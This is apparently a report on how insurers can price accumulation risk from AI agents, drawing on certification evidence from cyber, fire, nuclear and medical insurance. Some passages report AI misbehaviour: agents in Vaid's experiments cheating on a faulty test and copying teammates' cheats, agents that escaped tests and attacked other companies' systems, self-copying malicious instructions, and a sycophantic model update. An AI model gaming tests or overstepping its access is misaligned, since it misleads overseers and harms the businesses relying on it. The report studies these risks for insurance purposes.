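Tests, controls and action logs can help an insurer estimate the losses from one agent. An insurer that covers a thousand refund agents also needs to know how likely they are to fail at the same time. A certificate for one agent gives little information about this *accumulation risk*, the risk that one cause produces losses under many policies at once.

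### Why selling more policies doesn't help

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 per shop, and the insurer charges each shop $15,000, or $15 million in total. If the losses are independent, it pays about ten claims in a typical year, and premiums cover the claims in about 95 years out of 100. Now suppose that the shops' AI agents all run on one model, and that every shop loses $1 million when the model fails and nothing otherwise. The expected loss is still $10,000 per shop, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

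*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a formula for this problem. Let *q* be the yearly chance of a shared failure. With many policies, the average loss per policy is close to one of two amounts, depending on whether the failure happens that year. Differences between policyholders cancel out within a year, but nothing cancels the difference between a good year and a bad one. As the number of policies grows,

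variance of the average loss → *q*(1 − *q*) × (mean loss with the failure − mean loss without it)²

If *q* is 1 percent and the means differ by $1 million, the variance is 0.0099 × ($1 million)², so the standard deviation is about $99,500 per policy, however many policies the insurer sells. If losses were independent, it would be about $3,100 per policy for 1,000 policies and $1,000 for 10,000.

Spreading the policies across model providers helps somewhat. In this table, each provider has its own 1 percent chance of failing, so the expected loss is $10,000 per policy in every row.

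| How the 1,000 shops' losses arise | Standard deviation per policy | Largest loss from one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $3,100 | $1 million |
| From three providers, with a third of the shops each | $57,400 | $333 million |
| From three providers, with 80, 10 and 10 percent of the shops | $80,800 | $800 million |
| From one provider | $99,500 | $1 billion |

The middle rows assume that providers fail independently, which may be too optimistic. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* that researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can be correlated even across different providers.

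### Where a shared failure could come from

Over 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), according to Trout and colleagues. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60 percent of the underlying computing services.

A provider can cause losses without an outage. In 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after users found the model sycophantic. Suppose a similar change made refund agents grant one extra $100 refund in every hundred conversations. A shop with a million conversations a year would lose about $19,000 in a week, and 10,000 such shops would lose about $190 million.

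Models can also become unavailable. Anthropic's Fable 5 was available for three days in June 2026 before being withdrawn for several weeks under pressure from the US government, according to *Machine State of Mind* by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers. Few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, but the withdrawal of an established model would affect many more.

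Agents can also fail together because they share tools. Trout and colleagues mention a vulnerability that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce and could have exposed customer records. Researchers have also demonstrated malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, although none has caused a major loss. Costs could rise without any technical fault if an appeal court widened deployers' liability for their agents' promises. Every shop's false promises would then become more expensive, including those covered by policies already sold.

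According to Trout and colleagues, a single provider is less of a danger because each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. Vendors also replace much of their software every few months, which gives a hidden flaw less time to cause losses.

Reinsurance brokers disagree about the size of the problem. Gallagher Re warns that a flaw in a widely used model could cause simultaneous losses across industries and countries (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). Aon gave a similar warning in November (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). But analysts at Guy Carpenter have argued in a presentation that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually concerns catastrophe modellers (Actuarial Review,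 *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*). Their argument is most persuasive for outages, because insurers already model the failure of large cloud companies. It is less persuasive for an AI model that starts granting bad refunds unnoticed, which is less like the failures insurers already model.

### What an audit of one agent can contribute

An auditor can find out what the agent depends on. Laux and colleagues note that an outside scan may reveal that a company uses Claude but not what it uses Claude for. An auditor could record which model version the shop's agent uses to approve payments and which cloud company it goes through. However, according to Trout and colleagues, AIUC-1 has no controls for cloud companies and model providers. Its auditors therefore check how the shop's agent behaves but not how carefully the model provider tests its next update.

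The auditor could also test the backup by cutting off the main model and checking whether the backup takes over. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, lists such tests as possible evidence and stresses that the second source must be truly separate from the main one. A backup model in the same cloud region would not help if that region failed. The backup also has to follow the shop's refund policy, and the vendor may have tested only the main model for this.

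A working backup can reduce accumulation risk. If half the shops in the one-provider example escaped the loss because their backups worked, the standard deviation would halve to about $49,700 per policy. Halving the chance of the failure would lower it only to $70,500. But a backup helps only if something triggers the switch to it. An outage triggers it immediately, but a model that has become too generous may not, because it still appears to be working.

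Version control helps with that second kind of failure. A shop that stays on a tested version and tries each update on old conversations before adopting it is less likely to adopt a faulty update on the same day as everyone else. An auditor can check when the shop last changed versions and what tests it ran beforehand.

Good logs can show whether 500 claims have one cause. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the failed prompt on the underlying model without the vendor's software, then checking the agent's instructions and the documents it retrieved. If the model makes the same mistake on its own, the fault probably lies with the model's provider. The insurer could then warn its other policyholders before they suffer the same loss.

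The insurer can't learn from any of this how many of its other policyholders use the same provider. An auditor visiting one shop would write the same report for every row of the table. The insurer has to combine the answers from all its policies, and the right price for an agent may differ between insurers. An insurer whose policyholders all use Anthropic could reasonably charge less for a shop that uses Google, because that shop would add less to the insurer's losses in its worst year.

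A reinsurer needs the same information from many insurers. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of agents relies on the same providers, tools or data sources. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* found no public product that covers a failure hitting many insurers' policyholders at once. For now, insurers contain such losses mainly with exclusions and low coverage limits.

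### Agents that copy one another

Vaid's experiments on cheating show how a failure can spread between agents that work normally on their own. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

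Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Of these agents, 7 percent cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

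The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. When Vaid added a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying by Luna agents fell, but only from 96 to 68 percent.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and let each agent see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 percent. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

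A certifier who tested one Luna agent alone would have measured a 7 percent cheating rate and missed the 94 percent rate. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during evaluations. To test refund agents that share notes on past cases, a certifier could plant a note about an improper refund that the payment system accepted, then count how many agents treat it as a precedent. The result could be very different from Vaid's, because all of Vaid's experiments used programming problems with a faulty test and most used a planted cheat.

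Agents copying one another within a single company would mostly make one policy's loss larger. Copying would cause losses to accumulate across policies only if agents at different companies read one another's work, perhaps through a shared code library or a marketplace where agents trade. Trout and colleagues expect contact between agents at different companies to grow quickly, and estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study these failures full-time.

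### Could a common standard make things worse?

A standard may give every certified agent the same safeguards and the same weaknesses. If most vendors meet AIUC-1's requirement to detect prompt injection by buying the same filter, an attacker who gets past it once can get past it wherever it is used. A gap in AIUC's test library would leave the same weakness undetected in every agent tested with it. Nobody has yet published evidence that certified agents fail together more often than uncertified ones.

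An invented example shows why insurers should still take the risk of many agents failing together seriously. Without certification, each of 1,000 shops has an independent 10 percent chance a year of a $600,000 leak. Certification lowers this to 2 percent, but all the certified agents use the same filter, and there is a 1 percent chance that someone finds a way around it and causes a leak at every shop.

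| | Uncertified | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per shop | $60,000 | $17,900 |
| Standard deviation of the average loss per shop | $5,700 | $58,600 |
| Loss if someone defeats the shared filter | None | $600 million |

The certificate reduces the expected loss by 70 percent and makes the insurer's yearly result about ten times as variable. The shops are much better off, but one bad year could ruin an insurer that passed on the whole saving as a discount.

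A standard might add little to the similarity between agents, because uncertified vendors also use the same few models and popular tools, and AIUC-1 does not require everyone to buy the same filter. A common standard can also speed up repairs, because AIUC could add a newly discovered attack to every agent's next quarterly test. Certifiers could further reduce the risk of agents failing together by giving different agents different tests and recording which filter each one uses. Researchers could test whether certified agents fail together more often than uncertified ones by trying new attacks on agents from both groups that use the same models.

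### Published catastrophe scenarios

Catastrophe modellers normally estimate how likely an event is and how much it would cost insurers. Published work on AI has mostly described the events without estimating either.

The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents underwriting firms at Lloyd's, drew up a list of 65 AI loss scenarios. It removed the two that combined losses from many policies, one for property and one for liability and similar risks, but kept one in which automated vehicles fail systemically. Its survey in mid-2025 received 144 responses, nearly all from underwriters, and only four scenarios received enough answers to analyse. Bad professional advice from AI scored 3.8 out of 5 for the size of a loss, and downtime caused by an AI malfunction scored 2.87. These scores are opinions about a single loss relative to a typical policy's limit, so they can't show what would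 happen if thousands of policyholders lost money together.

CyberCube's framework has six families of events, from copyright disputes to failures of model providers, but gives no probabilities or loss estimates. Its separate paper, *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos*, estimates a 25 percent chance that claims will exceed an insurer's plan by 10 percentage points of premium and a 10 percent chance that they will exceed it by 20 points. These figures describe the volatility of cyber insurance, not the chance that many companies' agents fail together.

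Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They reason from the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, when insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted some construction projects and flights. The comparison illustrates how a withdrawal of insurance could deepen a crisis, but it does not show how likely the initial $100 billion loss is. Trout and colleagues want modellers to produce full scenarios, including the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years and how it would spread between policies.

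*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance mathematics to software subscriptions, argues that modellers can only calibrate scenarios in which many agents fail together by analogy with cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model updates. If those analogies suggest a yearly chance of anywhere between 0.2 and 2 percent that a shared failure costs $1 million per policy, the expected cost per policy is between $2,000 and $20,000 a year.

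Adding more certified agents would barely narrow that range. If a thousand agents run on one model for a year without a shared failure, they provide only one year of evidence about shared failures. An insurer would need about 300 years without a shared failure to be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of one was below 1 percent.

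## Have certificates and controls predicted losses in other lines of insurance?

Insurers have used inspections and certificates to choose and price risks for more than a century, so other lines of insurance offer some evidence on whether a certificate for an AI agent would predict its losses. The evidence is hard to interpret because certified firms can have fewer losses for several reasons. The required controls may prevent losses, firms that were already careful may be more likely to seek certificates, or insurers may cover only those certified firms that look safe for other reasons, such as experienced staff.

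### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose 1,000 shops run refund agents. Half are careful and have a 2 percent chance of a claim each year, while the careless half have a 10 percent chance. The certificate does nothing to prevent losses, but most careful shops get one and most careless shops don't bother:

| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful shops | 400 | 100 |
| Careless shops | 100 | 400 |
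| Expected claims in a year | 18 | 42 |
| Claims per 100 shops | 3.6 | 8.4 |

Certified shops make 57 percent fewer claims than uncertified ones, although the certificate itself doesn't prevent any claims. An insurer could still use it to set prices, because it helps identify the safer shops. But a large discount would give careless shops a reason to get certified too. If every shop did so, claims from certified shops would rise from 3.6 to 6 per 100, and a price based on the earlier rate would be far too low. A certificate that forced careless shops to become safer would remain more useful for pricing.

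An insurer could find out which kind of certificate it has by running a randomised trial. It could offer free certification to a random half of its applicants and cover both halves on the same terms. If the half offered certification made clearly fewer claims, certification would be the likely cause. The insurer would have to count every applicant that received the offer, including those that declined, because those that accept may be the careful ones. A cheaper method is to compare applicants that barely passed the audit with those that barely failed, since they should be similar in other ways. The cyber studies below use neither design, though one is an attempt to imitate a trial with survey data.

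### Questionnaires and cyber claims

Cyber insurance is the line most similar to insurance for AI agents because both cover software that changes quickly and faces attackers who adapt. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security.

Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) compares organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with cyber claims. The company owns the broker Marsh, so it earns money from arranging cyber insurance. It used US claims from November 2020 to November 2021, including reports of events that caused no insured loss. For each control, it divided the chance of an event among firms without the control by the chance among firms with it.

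The last two columns of this table, calculated from the company's figures, compare each group's chance of an event with the average for all firms, which is set to 1.

| Control | Ratio, without to with | Share of firms with it | Chance with it | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically enforced secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% | 0.85 | 4.72 |
| Managed administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% | 0.44 | 1.30 |
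| Security centre that monitors alerts | 2.19 | 88% | 0.88 | 1.92 |
| High-severity flaws patched within a week | 2.19 | 24% | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Yearly fake phishing emails to train staff | 1.76 | 89% | 0.92 | 1.62 |

Hardening has by far the highest ratio, but a firm that has it is only 15 percent safer than average because nearly every firm has it. The control is therefore mainly useful to insurers for identifying the few firms without it. Quick patching has a much lower ratio but would justify a larger discount, because few firms do it. Agent certificates would likewise become less useful for discounts if almost every vendor had one. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, is already so common that it is less useful for telling firms apart, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025).

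The hardening ratio may also depend on very few claims. If 1,000 firms had answered and 2 percent of those with hardening had an event, the 40 without it would have had only four or five. Two fewer events among those 40 would have cut the ratio to about 3.

The patching results suggest that some of these differences come from selection. Other firms were more than twice as likely to have an event as firms that patched high-severity flaws within a week. For critical flaws, which are more dangerous, they were only 1.57 times as likely. If patching explained the whole difference, patching critical flaws quickly should reduce events more. Perhaps only unusually well-run firms patch the less dangerous flaws within a week.

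MFA had a surprisingly weak result. Firms that required it for all administrator accounts were slightly more likely to have an event than firms that did not, with a ratio of 0.85. Firms that also required it for remote logins and for their most sensitive data did better, with a ratio of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA has to be widespread to work. Selection by insurers might also have lowered these ratios, because firms that lacked important controls risked being refused cover, and attacks on uninsured firms do not produce claims.

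The company examined each control separately and warns against multiplying the ratios, because firms with one control tend to have others. An underwriter who multiplied the five ratios in the table would conclude that a firm with none of these controls is nearly 140 times as likely to have an event as a firm with all of them.

The differences were smaller in newer research. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a serious cyber event. Firms had 10 percent fewer breaches for each additional 25 percent of their computers that had software to detect and respond to attacks. If those reductions compound, firms with full coverage would have about a third fewer breaches than firms with none. Firms using MFA that resists phishing were 9 percent less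 likely to have a breach than firms using weaker MFA.

Rehearsing the response to a breach cannot directly prevent one. Marsh suggests that planning encourages firms to improve their other defences, but well-run firms may also be more likely to rehearse. Either way, an underwriter can learn something about a firm by asking whether it rehearses. A shop that has practised switching off its refund agent may also be more careful about who can raise the refund cap.

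Outside scans don't depend on what firms report about themselves. Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* describes a comparison of Marsh McLennan's incident and claims records with data on 365,000 organisations from BitSight, which sells security ratings. Fourteen of BitSight's measures correlated with incidents. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues used visible network faults and signs of malicious traffic to predict which organisations would later report a breach. These scans are a better precedent for agent tests than questionnaires, because they measure the system directly. But these findings don't show that fixing a visible fault prevents a breach, because the fault may only be a sign of a badly run network.

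### Security measures at 993 Israeli firms

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the controls. They used a compulsory government survey from 2020 and 2021 that asked Israeli firms about 20 security measures and any cyber incidents in the past year. Their sample was the 993 firms that knew about security guidance the government had issued in 2017.

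In a simple comparison of similar firms, each additional security measure was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident, probably because firms buy more security after an attack or when they expect one. Gandal and Moore (2026) have since found that attacked firms later adopted more of the functions in NIST's cybersecurity framework than other firms did. An underwriter who looks only at a firm's current controls could therefore mistake a recent victim for an unusually safe firm.

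To deal with this problem, Gandal and colleagues compared firms that had fully implemented the 2017 guidance with firms that had not. The guidance came out about two years before the incidents in the survey, so firms had time to act on it. Those that fully implemented it averaged 15.8 measures and had a 42 percent chance of an incident. The others averaged 14.7 measures and had a 49 percent chance. If the extra 1.1 measures caused the whole gap of seven percentage points, each measure lowered the chance by about six points. After adjusting for size, industry and internet use, the researchers put the reduction at 4.7 points.

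Adopting six basic measures, including two-factor authentication, encryption and up-to-date software, lowered the estimated chance of an incident from 80 to 42 percent for large, high-revenue firms that used cloud services and sold online. The estimated effect is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a reduction of 81 percentage points to an increase of 5.

The method assumes that the firms implementing the guidance differed from the others only in ways the researchers measured. But a firm that works through more than 140 pages of guidance may also supervise its staff better. Among firms with all six basic measures, 47 percent of those that had implemented the guidance had an incident, compared with 65 percent of the rest. The researchers think the first group adopted the measures earlier, but greater general care could also explain the gap. They argue that their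 estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because some firms probably implemented the guidance in response to an attack.

An insurer could not set a discount from even a precise estimate, because the survey counted attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and only about a tenth of the firms that had an incident reported any harm.

### Cyber Essentials and HITRUST

These studies looked at controls, and there is less evidence on certificates. Gandal and colleagues mention a study of Norwegian electricity grid operators, which found that ISO 27001 certification had mixed effects on technical security. ISO 27001 certification covers how an organisation manages information security, much as ISO 42001 certification covers how it manages AI.

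The British government has much more impressive figures for Cyber Essentials, its certificate for basic security. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said that certified organisations were 92 percent less likely to make an insurance claim. According to *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) by CyberSmart, which sells help with getting the certificate, an earlier official figure was 80 percent fewer claims than among organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate.

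If selection alone explained the 92 percent figure, differences unrelated to the certificate would have to make uncertified organisations more than 12 times as likely to claim. Even the hardening ratio in Marsh McLennan's study was less than half that, so the certificate probably prevents some claims. But selection could be unusually strong here, since The Record reported that about 31,000 organisations held the certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1 percent of those eligible. Many certifiers also include insurance with the certificate, often for free. A firm that never chose its policy might forget to claim on it, which is less likely for a firm that deliberately bought the same policy.

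The minister also said that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. This could be better evidence, because these suppliers did not volunteer to be certified. However, customers that require the certificate may also choose their suppliers more carefully. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation* also surveyed certified organisations, and 80 percent of respondents agreed that the certificate can reduce the cost of a common attack. This shows that respondents have confidence in the certificate, but not that they lose less money.

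HITRUST, which sells security certification, publishes breach rates for the systems it certifies. HITRUST's *2026 Annual Trust Report* (2026) says that the share of these systems without a breach rose from 99.36 to 99.41 percent, and a later press release from HITRUST (2026) gives 99.62 percent. The figures come at least partly from the customers, since HITRUST (2025) says that certified organisations reported the 2024 breach rate of 0.59 percent.

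An infographic from HITRUST (2026) compares the breach rate of under 1 percent in its certified environments with a Munich Re survey in which more than 40 percent of organisations reported a breach. This comparison is misleading because a certified environment may be only part of an organisation. If a company had 50 separate systems, each with the same 0.59 percent annual chance of a breach as a HITRUST-certified environment, it would have a 26 percent chance of at least one breach in a year and a 45 percent chance over two years.

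HITRUST could make a much stronger case by comparing certified systems with similar uncertified ones over the same period. Certifiers of AI agents should do the same. A vendor that certifies one refund agent and sells ten others will have fewer incidents with the certified agent than with the other ten combined, even if all eleven are equally risky.

### The best and worst cyber insurers

Trout and colleagues also point to differences in insurers' *loss ratios*, the share of premiums that each insurer spends on claims and on defending against them. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the gap in average loss ratio between the best and worst quarter of groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that insurers reduce claims when they select customers carefully and help them with security.

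But the best quarter is defined as the insurers with the lowest loss ratios, so there would be a gap even if every insurer were equally skilled. If luck alone gave 20 insurers' loss ratios a standard deviation of 22 points, the five best and five worst would differ by about 53 points on average. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the gap would be about 73, and a wave of expensive ransomware claims could easily raise the standard deviation that much.

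Loss ratios also depend on prices. If a risk produces $80,000 in claims, an insurer that charges $200,000 for it has a loss ratio of 40 percent, while one that charges $100,000 has a ratio of 80 percent. The data also do not show which insurers required certificates. A fairer test would rank insurers by what they required of customers in 2019 and compare their claims in 2020, adjusting for the size and industry of those customers.

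Trout and colleagues note that the specialist insurers Corvus and Beazley, which help customers improve their security, report low loss ratios. Beazley also issues the policies of AIUC, Trout's employer, which therefore has an interest in Beazley's reputation. In Germany, a survey found that insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent across the economy. Allianz, which sells cyber insurance, published that comparison, and the businesses that bought insurance may already have been more careful. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers make their customers more secure.

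### Turning inspections into fire insurance prices

Property insurers have a more developed system for turning inspections into prices. The US Insurance Services Office (unrelated to the standards body ISO) scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on their ability to fight fires. It uses the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which descends from a 1915 schedule and, as Trout and colleagues explain, covers emergency communications, the fire department's equipment and training, and the water supply.

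The Office converts the score into one of ten classes, most of them ten points wide, and insurers can set a different price for each class. In an invented example, a town scores 58, which puts it in class 5. It then buys a fire engine and trains more firefighters, which raises its score to 72 and moves it to class 3. If an insurer charges 8 percent less for fire cover in class 3 than in class 5, a household that was paying $600 a year for the fire part of its policy saves $48 a year. A smaller improvement might save the household nothing if it left the town in class 5.

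The Office's Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule works similarly. It uses more than 1,200 data points to assess whether a community has adopted up-to-date building codes and how well it enforces them. A town with an excellent code but no building inspectors should therefore get a poor grade. Enforcement matters for agents too, because a vendor can write a good refund policy without enforcing it in the payment system.

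Self-selection is less of a problem for these schedules than for certificates. A household gets its town's score without applying for it, so careful and careless households on the same street get the same discount. But richer towns may have both better fire departments and newer houses, so an insurer would still have to compare similar houses across towns.

It is less clear how accurately the scores predict losses. Trout and colleagues say that the discounts exist because the schedules work, and cite an estimate that adopting updated building codes brings $11 in benefits for each dollar spent. That estimate is evidence for adopting the codes, but it doesn't show that a town scoring 72 has fewer fire losses than one scoring 58.

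Property insurers have enough customers to check whether the number of claims differs between classes. To have a four in five chance of detecting an 8 percent difference, they would need about 2,300 claims from each class. If one house in 300 had a fire claim each year, about 700,000 houses per class would produce that many claims in a year.

Trout and colleagues would like a similar score for AI agents, based on safeguards, monitoring, stress tests and governance. Without claims data, experts would have to judge how many points a refund cap is worth compared with a check for invented policies. A single score could also hide the absence of the most important feature, since an agent could earn full marks for governance and still have no refund cap.

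### Electrical goods, cars, reactors and anaesthetics

In 1894, property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to deal with fires from electrical equipment. UL wrote standards and tested products, and insurers and shops came to expect its mark. Later, electrical codes and regulations incorporated some of its standards. According to Trout and colleagues, UL introduced a standard in 1996 for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking, and the US electrical code required these devices from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

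That is a 27 percent fall, but better appliances and the replacement of old wiring may explain part of it. Insurers also no longer fund UL, so their main contribution was creating it a century earlier. The code required the devices in new work, which reached more careless builders than a voluntary mark could.

Crash tests are closer to performance evaluations of agents because they measure how a product behaves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers set up, tests and rates cars. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover was 27 percent lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in cars from 1995 to 1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of this to design changes that the institute's ratings prompted. They also cite a 2022 study by Brumbelow, which found that the institute's headlight ratings correlate with crash rates at night. The design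 changes are the stronger evidence, because careful drivers may choose cars with better ratings, which could explain some of the headlight correlation, but their care doesn't make roofs stronger.

Nuclear insurers had very few accidents to learn from. Trout and colleagues, citing a study by Gudgel, report that premiums for nuclear plants have long differed by up to about 40 percent depending on engineers' safety reports. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while a US government report put it at once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude. This is encouraging for insurers who have to price cover for AI agents without claims data, although such an estimate can still be several times too high or too low.

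Serious incidents at US nuclear plants became much rarer after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The plants' operators set up an institute, backed by a mutual insurer, to inspect one another's plants and share incident reports. A mutual belongs to its policyholders, so each operator had a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But the government also tightened regulation after the accident, and operators had just seen how much a meltdown could cost them, so these may also have contributed to the decline. The 40 percent figure shows how much weight insurers gave to inspections, not how many incidents the discounts prevented.

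Anaesthesia is the best example of what insurers can learn by pooling claims. American malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society collected confidential claims files, looked for common causes and recommended safer practices. Trout and colleagues say that doctors who adopted these practices paid 15 to 25 percent less for insurance. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s.

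The claims project probably helped, but hospitals also introduced better monitors, safer drugs and better training during those years. The files could show why patients died but not how often, because they did not include the millions of operations without a claim. Death and permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 percent of claims, which could partly reflect more claims for minor injuries. The insurers contributed most clearly by assembling enough files for doctors to see patterns that no single hospital or insurer could.

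### How AI agents compare

Most of these cases had at least some of four advantages: stable technology, many similar units, pooled claims and repeated inspection. Fire insurance has all four. Nuclear insurers covered few reactors, but the reactors changed slowly and inspectors returned regularly. Cyber insurance has always lacked stable technology, and major insurers didn't form CyberAcuView, a company for sharing their data, until 2021.

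Repeated inspection is the condition that AI agents meet best. AIUC-1 requires new tests every three months, and repeating a software test costs far less than sending an engineer back to a power plant. Frequent inspections are still useful only if the inspector reports the results honestly, as the audits in Gujarat showed.

AI agents only partly meet the condition of having many similar units. Thousands of shops can run the same vendor's refund agent, but they choose different refund caps and serve different customers. Agents that share a model may also fail together, so their results provide less evidence than independent results would.

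Insurers do not yet pool claims data for AI agents. Trout and colleagues argue that sharing should be easier than in cyber insurance, because a figure such as a hallucination rate neither helps attackers nor identifies anyone. They also expect the data to become outdated quickly, which makes it less valuable to keep secret. But an insurer with the only useful claims data could still earn more by keeping it private for a year than by sharing it.

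AI agents change quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that a cycle of developing a product, releasing it and learning from its use takes about eight months for agents, compared with ten years for cars and fifty for nuclear plants. They see the short cycle as a chance to improve agents faster, but it also leaves insurers less time to collect claims data before the product changes.

Suppose 10 percent of uncertified refund agents leak data each year and certification reduces that share by a fifth. An insurer would need about 5,300 certified agents and 5,300 uncertified ones, all failing independently, to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference within eight months. If certification halved the share instead, about 700 agents in each group would be enough.

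## How do insurers use certificates and test results today?

Most cover for AI agents still comes from policies that businesses bought without showing a certificate. Insurers call this *silent coverage* because the policies neither mention nor exclude AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites AIUC's estimate that silent coverage accounts for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents. AIUC sells *affirmative coverage*, which explicitly includes AI losses, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. But a February 2026 finding by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re points the same way. It found that general liability insurers do not "model, underwrite, or price AI risks", so they have no use for an agent's test results.

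Some insurers are now excluding AI losses, while others are selling policies that name them. For the shop with the refund agent, the main types of cover compare roughly as follows:

| Cover | Losses it may pay for | Losses it leaves with the shop |
|---|---|---|
| General liability, no AI wording | Injury, property damage, defamation | Wrong refunds and broken promises about money |
| General liability with the broadest standard AI exclusion | The same, if generative AI played no part | Anything arising from the agent |
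| Cyber | Data leaks, interrupted business, investigations | Perhaps bad decisions within the agent's authority |
| AXA XL's AI addition to its cyber policy | Corrupted training data, claims over usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | All of these, if the shop uses another company's AI service |
| Testudo's AI liability policy | Other people's losses from wrong answers, leaks, injury or defamation | Refunds the shop itself paid by mistake |

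### Cyber policies after the summer of 2026

The refund agent's most expensive loss, the data leak, would normally fall under a cyber policy. Cyber insurers had to review these policies after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies' systems. MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers reviewing their wording, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Most were clarifying how the wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE said it still covers a conventional cyber incident when AI is the cause, and Beazley said it was developing new cover.

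Cyber policies are harder to apply when an agent misuses access it already has, because most require a security event, such as an intruder entering the system. The shop can point to an attacker if a stranger tricks the refund agent into revealing customer records, but nobody has broken in if the agent approves every disputed refund for a weekend. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) thinks an expensive decision by a system working as designed may look more like an operational or professional-liability loss. CSIS describes advice to security chiefs to check how their policy defines "user", because a policy that limits the term to employees and contractors might not cover a rogue agent's actions.

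The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for agents. From this, CSIS concludes that the market responded to the summer's incidents with exclusions. But OpenAI did not disclose its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack until 21 July, so the disclosure cannot have prompted the drafting. Claims Journal found that some insurers were discussing exclusions for failures that hit many policyholders at once and for costly decisions by agents working as designed. None of the insurers it quotes mentions asking for a certificate or a test result.

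### The exclusions of January 2026

ISO had already introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which took effect in January 2026. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, their definition of generative AI includes any trained system with "the ability to create content or responses". The refund agent clearly fits this definition. The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

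The shop would lose less than the wording suggests, because a general liability policy would not normally pay for a broken refund promise anyway. The exclusion would matter if the agent told a customer that a recalled heater was safe and the heater then burned down the house. It could also affect businesses that barely use AI. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes explains that a builder who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on the whole project.

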